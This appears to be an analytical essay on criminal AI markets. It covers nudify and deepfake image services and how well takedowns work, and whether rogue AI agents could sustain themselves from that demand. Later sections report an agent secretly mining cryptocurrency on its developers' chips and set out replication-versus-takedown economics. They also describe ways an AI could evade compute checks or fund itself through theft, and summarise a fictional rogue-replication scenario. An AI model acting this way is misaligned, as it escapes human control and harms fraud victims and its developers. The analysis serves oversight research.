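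Security companies disagree about how common it is for sellers to depend on mainstream commercial models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* finds that the market is consolidating around sellers who exploit these models. Group-IB reports a growing preference for models that sellers host themselves, which AI companies cannot switch off. The two findings could describe different sellers, or the companies may be watching different forums.

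If mainstream companies managed to shut these sellers out, the sellers could switch to open-weight models. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models take 5 to 13 months to match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. Cutting off a reseller would therefore set its customers back by about a year at most, as long as developers keep releasing new open-weight models and the seller can afford the computers to run them.

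## AI tools for sexual images and attempts to ban them

AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent are closer to a true prohibited good than criminal chatbots are. Customers want the images themselves, other people suffer the harm, and several governments have made parts of the trade a crime. Demand also seems far larger. By the best count, one criminal chatbot had about 200 customers, while the most popular website for making fake nudes attracts about 9 million visitors a month, though few of them may pay.

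The supply takes three forms:

- Nudify services are websites, apps and chat bots that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or a sexual video.
- Publication sites show finished images and videos, mostly of famous women, to anyone who visits.
- Model variants are altered versions of open-weight image models, and many of them depict one particular person. Users can download them and make as many pictures as they like on their own computers.

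Action against one of these may not affect the others. For instance, someone who has downloaded a model variant no longer needs a website.

### Visitors, revenue and downloads

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online harms, found 181 nudify websites in March 2026. Its report, *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), is the broadest count of these services. Based on estimates from the traffic-measurement company SimilarWeb, it puts the sites' total at 40.1 million unique visitors a month.

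This probably overstates how many people want fake nudes. Someone who visits three of the sites may count three times, and the list includes face-swapping and photo-editing tools that also have lawful uses. But the list leaves out Telegram bots and sites that an ordinary search would not find.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tracks a narrower set of sites. Its *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4 per cent in six months. ISD's top ten received about 54 million a month the following winter. The trade is unlikely to have grown fivefold so quickly, so most of the difference must come from which sites each organisation counted.

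Revenue is harder to estimate because the traffic figures don't show what share of visitors pay. Services typically give away one to five images, then charge 10 to 50 cents per image or $10 to $20 a month. If one in 500 of the visitors in ISD's figures spent $10 a month, the 181 sites would take in about $800,000 a month, or about $8 million if one in 50 did.

One service claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions to people who referred customers, at up to 40 per cent of what those customers spent. If so, those customers spent at least $6.5 million. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, wrote in *Don't Look at This Photograph* that it could not verify the claim.

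The Tech Transparency Project, a research group whose findings ISD cites, gives a larger figure. In January 2026 it identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. The apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million. With so many downloads, most users probably wanted the apps for other purposes, so fake nudes could account for only a small part of that revenue.

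*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the main study of model variants. It covers every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Most of the models were LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an existing model a new face. A user can make one from about 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes. The researchers also checked a separate set of models by hand and found 2,083 that depicted identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women.

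Some people may have used these models for innocent pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent as "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags.

Civitai's users tipped the makers roughly $1,500 in total, or about 4 cents a model, so hardly any of this supply depended on their money. ISD found people on the anonymous forum 4chan who made fake nudes for strangers, apparently for admiration. The usual account of replacement does not explain suppliers who work for little or nothing, and fining them or blocking their payments would take away little that they care about.

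Other makers do run businesses. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) linked 668 image models, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters, to a single commission service. It had a price list and displayed 914 completed orders.

### What the laws prohibit

The American Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) explains that the act makes it a federal crime to publish a sexually explicit forgery of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm and the image is not a matter of public concern. The authorities can confiscate property used in the crime, including domain names. Platforms must promptly remove such images when someone reports them.

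The Act makes it a crime to publish these images, so prosecutors may find it harder to use against a nudify service that sends an image only to the customer who ordered it than against a site that displays thousands.

Britain went further in February 2026, when it became a crime to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act, passed that April, also criminalises supplying nudify tools. The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so its effects can't be measured yet.

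### When a publication site closes

MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for publishing deepfake pornography, closed on 5 May 2025, saying that an essential service provider had permanently cut it off. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened next on 4chan and two large pornography forums, which it calls Website A and Website B.

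For each section likely to contain fake images of real people, they built a forecast from a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections, chosen so that the mix matched the section's activity before the two events. If the mix then averaged 100 posts a week and the section got 150, the estimated effect was 50 extra posts a week. They ran the same test on the other sections, where they expected no effect, and ranked the results by how sharply each section departed from its forecast.

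| Section | Change in weekly posts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The first three sections grew unusually fast, while the changes in the other two could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86 per cent asked for a fake sexual image, usually of a private individual such as a classmate or coworker.

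Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law mainly moved the activity elsewhere, but the numbers don't fit that conclusion well. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts per week. Its growth also began in March, before either event. The researchers think this could reflect anticipation of the law or of a British enforcement deadline.

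A simpler explanation for much of the growth is that AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout 2025. The forecasts were based on ordinary pornography, which would not have benefited in the same way. Website B's "AI-generated" section can also include pictures of people who don't exist. The study is good evidence that the two events did not cause a large fall in activity on these forums, but weak evidence that they caused the rise.

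### Domain seizures and lawsuits

In June 2026 the Justice Department seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, its first domain seizures under the Take It Down Act. French investigators had found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on CFake, which had 200,000 user accounts and 4 million monthly views. French police arrested a man in Nice and accuse him of helping to run CFake.

Seizing a domain redirects a web address but does not affect the server or its files, so many attack-for-hire sites reopened within days. CFake may be slower to return because of the arrest. No before-and-after figures for its users seem to be available, so it is unclear whether they went to other sites.

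The seizure may have helped some victims even if the site's visitors moved to other sites. A drug user whose dealer goes to prison can buy the same drug from someone else, but visitors who find fake images on another site won't necessarily find the ones the seized site held. Unless somebody has copied those images, the people in them are less exposed than before.

Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced in September 2026 that his office had seized 12 more domains. The sites carried AI-generated sexual videos of more than 1,200 people, according to *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026). Some apparently also let users create such videos. Fox 5 NY's *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn websites in historic AI takedown* reports that investigators were still looking for the operators.

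Bragg claims jurisdiction over any site that people can view in New York, wherever its operators made the images. This lets his office act against foreign sites, but it doesn't enable the office to arrest their owners. He expects some owners to try new domains and has promised to pursue them. No before-and-after count is public here either, and outsiders would find it hard to produce one because his office did not release the list of sites.

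San Francisco filed civil suits against the operators of an initial 16 nudify sites in August 2024. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that 18 months later, two defendants had settled, the city expected to win by default against at least three others, and 11 sites had shut down, "at least in California". Sites that block only Californians can still serve customers elsewhere.

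Other nudify services kept operating. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Since traffic to Indicator's ten leading sites rose by only 4 per cent over six months, Clothoff may have drawn most of its new visitors from rivals. Nobody seems to have traced whether those visitors came from the sites that closed.

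### Pressure on the companies nudify services rely on

Nudify services need to collect payments and put a lot of effort into disguising them. Clothoff sent customers through other websites to deceive online payment firms, according to CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) reports that Clothoff also passed off its sales as gaming content on the marketplace G2A, which suspended the sellers. Clothoff was still getting traffic in October 2025.

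ISD examined 28 sites closely and found that some card payments ended up as cryptocurrency. At least four of the sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One large site recruited "dealers" to accept customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. These arrangements impose avoidance costs like those drug dealers face, but some services still charge only about $1 an image.

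Payment firms probably had more effect on Civitai. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the site's spring 2025 ban on models of real people to new regulation and pressure from payment processors. Unlike Clothoff, Civitai had a large lawful business to protect.

An investigation by the news site 404 Media, cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. That is about 15 per cent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Users may have moved others to places the journalists didn't check.

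Wang and colleagues found a similar rush when they studied image models that broke the main sharing sites' rules. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. CivArchive, which publishes no content rules, added many such models that month, 79 per cent of them on 24 April. In May 2026, 997 models that Civitai had removed were still available through CivArchive. These included all kinds of prohibited model, not just models of real people.

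Across eight sites, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models that advertised the likeness of a real person. Civitai's ban may have removed most such models from public view, but the two studies are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues searched for terms associated with prohibited uses, which could miss a model whose description gives only a celebrity's name.

Google and Apple have also removed most of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project identified in their app stores. ISD still found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches found none in June. Photo editors that can do the same thing but have blander descriptions may remain. On Telegram, new bots have quickly replaced those removed, and many bots tell customers in advance where to go if the bot disappears.

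Hosting companies look like a better target for pressure because so many sites share a few suppliers. The internet company Cloudflare serves 104 of ISD's 181 sites. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of the 85 sites they reviewed, and that 53 let customers log in with a Google account. ISD warns that operators could quickly switch suppliers, so several companies would have to act together. MrDeepfakes apparently closed because it lost a supplier, though its owners may also have wanted to quit before the new law took effect.

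### Domains, payments and search compared

ISD's figures for the ten most popular nudify sites show how people reached them between December 2025 and February 2026:

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Through a search engine | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Through a link on another website | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
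| From social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| From display advertisements | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

These sites would lose at most a quarter of their visits at first if search engines stopped listing them. People who already know the address would keep coming, and Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* suggests that the most popular services have many repeat customers.

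The loss could grow, however, because fewer new customers would find the site. Suppose a site has 1,000 regular customers, loses a tenth of them each month and gains 100 new ones, half of them through search. If it disappears from search results and gains only 50 a month, its number of regular customers will fall towards 500.

A domain seizure immediately stops all visits to an address, including direct ones. The effect lasts until customers find the site's new address, so removing the site from search results as well should make a seizure more effective. But a seizure affects only one address, and ISD found at least 12 groups of sites with a common operator among the 28 it examined closely. Customers of a closed site may move to another run by the same people.

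Cutting off payments leaves a nudify site online but removes the financial reason for running it. If payment firms could do this to the whole trade, newcomers would have little to gain by replacing the sites that closed. They probably can't, because sites can take cryptocurrency instead, although some customers, especially teenagers, may find it too much trouble to use. No study seems to have measured how much revenue a nudify service loses when it can no longer take cards.

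Some of the demand depends on convenience. In late 2025 and early January 2026, X users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress her. ISD found more than 428,000 posts between November and the start of April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them from the end of December to 11 January. xAI restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added further safeguards on 14 January. Once Grok stopped complying, requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Some people may have lost interest as the news coverage faded, and others may have gone to nudify services.

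None of these measures affects people who run a downloaded model at home, and 4chan users share step-by-step guides to doing so. If most nudify customers are as casual as many of Grok's users seem to have been, few will follow those guides when the websites become harder to use.

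## Could AI systems outside human control live off this demand?

As far as anyone knows, people run all the AI services described so far and keep the profits. If an AI system ran one itself, how worrying that was would depend partly on who kept the money.

### Three kinds of seller

The owner of a criminal AI service usually sells access to an obedient tool, and finds customers, takes payment and pays the bills himself.

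He could hand these chores to an AI agent, a system that uses software to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agent would advertise, deal with customers and rent computers, and he would collect the profit. A rogue AI would do the same work but spend the income on its own running costs and perhaps on more copies of itself.

| Seller | Who keeps the profit | What happens if police arrest the person behind it |
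|---|---|---|
| Person selling an obedient tool | The person | Sales stop unless somebody else takes over |
| Person's agent | Its owner | The agent may keep trading until something breaks or its money runs out |
| Rogue AI | The AI system | There may be nobody to arrest |

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to divide the earnings of an agent that copies itself. The copies can share a cryptocurrency wallet with their developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the funds. Each copy can have its own wallet but pay the developer a kind of tax once its balance is high enough. Or each copy can keep everything it earns. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because they give people a reason to build such agents. If so, a rogue AI would probably enter a market where people already ran similar agents for profit.

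A person's agent could also become a rogue AI without rebelling. If its owner died or lost interest, an agent with its own wallet might keep operating. The agents that Qu and colleagues discuss still pursue a goal a developer gave them, such as making money.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to break even over some period, such as a week, as

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

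E[R] is expected revenue. Inference means running the AI model itself. The other costs are outside software and services, rented computers and storage, payment fees, and work on failed attempts.

An agent that charges $40 for a small programming job and spends $30 doing it makes $10 a job if every customer pays. If only 75 per cent pay, its average income is $30 a job and it breaks even. If fewer pay, it slowly runs out of money. A rival that charges $20 would also ruin it, because the agent would have to give up the work or match the price and lose $10 on every job.

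Failed attempts can make up much of the cost. If each attempt costs $15 and half of them fail, the agent spends an average of $30 per completed job. If only a quarter failed, it would spend $20 and could just cover its costs at the rival's price.

An agent also needs savings. If it starts with $50, spends $30 on its first job and the customer doesn't pay, it has $20 left, which is too little for another $30 job. It then fails even if the business would have been profitable in the long run.

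### Attempts to make AI systems pay their way

In the most realistic test so far, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026, *OpenLife*) ran six agents for about 12 weeks and left them to earn money from strangers on the internet. During the run, they removed a standard instruction against pursuing self-preservation and told the agents they were artificial life.

The agents started with $600, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays one agent had written and put on sale. This was the first money any of them had earned on its own initiative, and it equalled eight hours of the allowance.

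The agents caused some of their own problems. Early on, one woke every five minutes overnight and used up most of its daily budget that way. Another accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it before checking who had sent it. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model can be good at solving problems people give it but much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running.

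Many websites also require a phone number or a test meant to keep out bots, and some blocked the agents' attempts to make money. The researchers created accounts for the agents and fixed failures, so even the $5 sale depended on human help.

OpenLife says little about criminal demand, because its agents offered things like essays and games, not phishing kits. It reports no sign that the agents sought harmful ways to get resources. An agent willing to sell anything might have earned more.

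Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, simulated AI agents that did not have to find customers. They ran 24 worlds, each with six agents and lasting up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of "energy", used 3 units a day plus 0.08 each time it called its model, and dropped out when it ran out. It could gain more by solving hacking puzzles. Each world offered three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

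In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. They used about 3,840 units to keep running, based on the number of days they survived and the calls they made. Their earnings covered only about a quarter of that, and their starting energy covered nearly all the rest.

There was enough paid work to support the agents. A day's puzzles were worth 70 units, and six agents needed about 29 units a day to run. They failed because they solved too few puzzles. They also gave and lent each other energy, which often kept a poor agent going for another day, but the group as a whole still earned too little. In a separate world with no paid work, the agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing to one another. Since the experimenters set the tasks and the rewards, these results don't show whether real customers would buy from such agents.

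The Automaton, a free template from a project called Conway, is a commercial attempt at a self-funding agent. According to Conway, each agent creates its own wallet when it first runs, then follows a starting instruction from its creator. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* explains that the agent cuts back when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Conway also claims to sell computing power to agents for cryptocurrency without checking anyone's identity. Bankless cautions that nobody has verified that this works at any meaningful scale.

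TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Conway's founder, reports that thousands of these agents were already running. It says agents were using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed to make money from prediction markets and software. These are the project's own claims about the number of agents and their spending. There seem to be no independent figures for what the agents earn.

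Some agents do earn money. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post whose author said his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the AI company MiniMax, which says one of its models can run for about $1 an hour. Running that model for a week would cost about $168, which $200 would just cover. But the two figures describe different systems, and a person set up the blogging agent.

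In another case, an agent turned to making money without being asked. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an agent trained by a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted the team's chips to mining cryptocurrency. A firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team traced it to times when the agent was running code. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* adds that the team then tightened the restrictions on the model.

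This incident is evidence that training can produce unauthorised money-making, but it doesn't show that an AI system has ever supported itself. The account includes no earnings figures and doesn't identify who controlled the wallet. The agent also ran on its developers' servers, so they could switch it off.

### Would customers pay, and could the AI use the money?

The argument that demand would sustain rogue AI needs four premises:

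1. Customers will pay for what an unrestricted AI can do.
2. A rogue AI can take their money and buy computing power with it.
3. It can compete with free models and with obedient ones.
4. When somebody deletes a copy, another replaces it.

There are some customers, and one AI system might not need many. Running an agent at $1 an hour costs about $730 a month, which 37 people paying $20 each would cover. The service that Positive Technologies and ITMO examined had about 200 paying customers. Serving customers would add to the cost, but existing demand could probably support at least a few such agents if they had no competitors.

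A rogue AI could also sell lawful work. *On economics of a s i agents*, a forum post, models an AI that takes jobs that would take a skilled person 40 hours. It succeeds half the time, and a second AI catches 45 per cent of the failures before they reach a customer, so about 64 per cent of the delivered work is good. Each delivery costs roughly $1,000 and sells for $6,000, and the two AIs together make $2 million to $3 million a year.

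The hard part in this model is starting the business. The post treats this as a task that would take a person 160 hours, and gives the AI a 16 per cent chance of success at each attempt, or an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The estimated profits look far too high. The $6,000 price is what a person would charge for the work. If a rogue AI could do it for $1,000, so could a company's AI, and competition would push the price down towards the cost. Customers would also have to tolerate bad work in about a third of deliveries. The post's figures for how quickly customers leave are, by its own account, not based on data.

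However, the post's timetable may be too slow. It assumes that in February 2026 the best models could complete five-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, and that this task length doubles every seven months. At that rate, no model would reach 16 hours until early 2027, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) already puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

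Taking payment is fairly easy. Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and needs no bank account or proof of identity. Some companies that sell access to AI models already accept cryptocurrency.

Spending the money safely is harder. A rogue AI that rents a company's model depends on that company, which can cut it off however much money it has. If it runs an open-weight model instead, it needs someone willing to rent it suitable computers. Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire people through the site RentaHuman, so a rogue AI might pay someone to open an account. But that person could keep the money or report the AI.

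### Competing with free and obedient models

I think the argument that rogue AI could live off this demand is weakest on competition. Someone who can download an unrestricted model has no reason to pay a rogue AI for the same thing. The rogue AI would have to offer something extra, such as running a whole fraud campaign.

A rogue AI could charge less than a human seller because it doesn't need wages and can't go to prison. In an earlier example, a seller with 200 subscribers had to charge each an extra $4 a month to make up for the risk of prison. If he also wanted $2,000 a month for his time, he would have to add another $10. A rogue AI with the same other costs could charge $14 less, which is a lot for a service that costs $20 to $50.

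But a person who used an agent to run his service would also save most of that time, so the difference in price would shrink towards $4. The rogue AI would have extra costs, such as hiding, keeping spare copies and paying people to pass identity checks for it. A human owner can also cover a bad month from his savings. The rogue AI might still be able to charge less, but its advantage would be small and could easily disappear.

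Free entry would make this worse, because people could set up similar agents and keep the profits until little was left for a rogue AI to spend on copying itself.

Another objection is that buyers want a tool that does what they tell it to. A seller with its own aims might keep the data a fraudster has stolen or blackmail him, so he would choose an obedient service if he could.

A buyer on an anonymous forum can't tell whether the seller is a rogue AI. He sees a username, a price and perhaps some reviews, and a rogue AI could have all of these. If it needed repeat customers, it would also have a reason to follow their instructions. So I think a rogue AI need not lose customers for being rogue, but it would still have to match other sellers on price and quality.

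A few buyers may prefer an AI with no owner out of curiosity. The $5 book in OpenLife was called *Living AI*, and its author's unusual situation may have been part of the appeal. The OpenLife agents also devised ways to prove to each other that no human was secretly writing their messages. Qu and colleagues report that most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically meme coins (joke cryptocurrencies). Buyers' curiosity would probably fade if such agents became common.

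### Replacing deleted copies

Like the customers of an arrested drug dealer, the customers of a rogue AI that sold phishing kits would still want to buy if the authorities deleted it. But they could turn to a human seller or a free model, so demand may produce a new supplier that isn't a rogue AI.

One rogue AI can take over from another only if a second one exists. It could be a surviving copy, a new system that has escaped from its developers, or one that somebody released on purpose. A drug crew can usually recruit people who live nearby and need money, but there is no similar pool of rogue AIs to draw on.

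Survival therefore depends mainly on copying. Qu and colleagues state the condition as

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

This means new copies must start faster than existing ones are shut down. An agent that can pay its bills but can't copy itself fails this test, because one hosting company can shut it down by closing its account.

The rate of copying also depends on profit, so low profits would make a population of rogue AIs much easier to suppress. Imagine 100 copies that each clear $10 a week after costs, when starting a new copy costs $50. Together they can pay for 20 new copies a week, so the authorities would have to delete more than 20 a week to shrink the population. If competition cuts the profit to $5 a copy, the group can pay for only 10 new copies a week, and deleting more than 10 would be enough.

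Copies of the same system may also fail together. If they all use one hosting company or share one wallet, the authorities could stop many of them at once. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize such an agent's funds. But they point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level, so the authorities might have to act where the agent spends its money.

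Nobody seems to have measured how fast real AI agents could copy themselves while trying to earn enough money to keep running, or how fast the authorities would find them.

### Income that needs no customers

A rogue AI might not need willing buyers, because it could steal money, defraud people or use other people's computers. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that crime pays better than lawful work, even if its creator never intended this. They think training AI systems to respect the law would reduce the danger without removing it.

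An AI that commits fraud doesn't have to compete with free models, because its victims aren't comparing prices. If an agent costs $1 an hour to run, a single theft of $730 would pay for a month. Ransomware victims paid about $814 million in 2024, and a thousandth of that would keep about 90 such agents running for a year. An agent can also reduce its costs by stealing computing power, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency on chips its developers had paid for.

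If rogue AIs could live by theft, shrinking the market for criminal AI services would not stop them. But theft is more likely to expose them. Victims often go to the police, which a customer who has bought a phishing kit is unlikely to do, and a company may notice that its computers are doing someone else's work. Alibaba's firewall flagged the suspicious traffic from ROME's servers before anyone suspected the agent.

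### Can anyone police computing power?

However it gets its money, a rogue AI needs chips to run on, and chips are much harder to get than copies of its software. People disagree about whether anyone could control access to chips. One such debate followed *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), which calls for a treaty to stop AI systems that can copy themselves from spreading.

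One view is that online crime is hard to stop, but that buying computing power with the proceeds is relatively easy to stop. The more copies a rogue AI runs, the more activity there is to notice. Large models are especially conspicuous. A model whose parameters take up 5 terabytes needs at least eight data-centre machines, each with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Rental companies could check who was hiring that much equipment and why.

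The opposing view is that there are too many ways around such checks. One participant in the debate had just rented three eight-chip machines without proving his identity. A rogue AI could pay people to buy chips in shops, set up fake companies, or keep its equipment in ordinary offices in countries with lax rules. If it split into dozens of separate groups, discovering one would not necessarily expose the others. Qu and colleagues also conclude that central control would affect how common these agents were but could not prevent them entirely.

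Both sides could be right, because keeping the number of rogue AIs low is much easier than finding every one. Even the participant who doubted that governments could shut down all rogue AIs thought governments could keep them away from most of the world's chips.

Controls on computing power could also make rogue AIs unprofitable without blocking every purchase, if they made evasion expensive enough. Suppose the agent that charges $40 a job has costs of $30, including $20 for computing power. If it has to buy that computing power through a middleman who charges 50 per cent extra, its costs rise to $40 and its profit disappears.

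The agent could save money and avoid attention by using a smaller model such as Mistral-7B, which can run on a good home computer. But a small model is usually less capable, so it would complete fewer jobs and earn less. A rogue AI has to be capable enough to cover its costs and small enough to hide, which will become easier if small models keep improving.

### A scenario in which rogue AIs spread

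*Rogue Replication Timeline* is a fictional scenario, with forecasts, about what could happen if rogue AIs managed to support themselves. In the story, somebody releases an open-weight model in mid-2026 that is capable enough to do this, and people start sending out copies with instructions to make money and replicate. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027.

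In one imagined future, 70 per cent of rogue AI systems in November are devoted to earning money, by legal and illegal means. Another 20 per cent work on cyberwarfare, 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent are trying to cause destruction. These percentages are guesses, and no such wave of rogue AI systems seems to have been reported by early October 2026.

Governments in the scenario make cloud companies check their customers' identities, but many rogue AIs get around the checks by hacking, or by paying or deceiving people. One cloud provider works out that a customer is probably a powerful AI. Reporting it would probably mean losing the equipment without compensation, so the provider or one of its employees copies the model and sells access. This is believable, because identity checks work only if the companies running them would rather lose a customer than keep quiet.

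Most of the money-making AIs in the story send some of their income to the people or companies that released them. They count as rogue because nobody can control them anymore, even though many still follow their original instructions. Their numbers grow quickly, partly because people give them starting money and expect a return. Arresting those people might prevent new releases, but it would not stop the copies already running.
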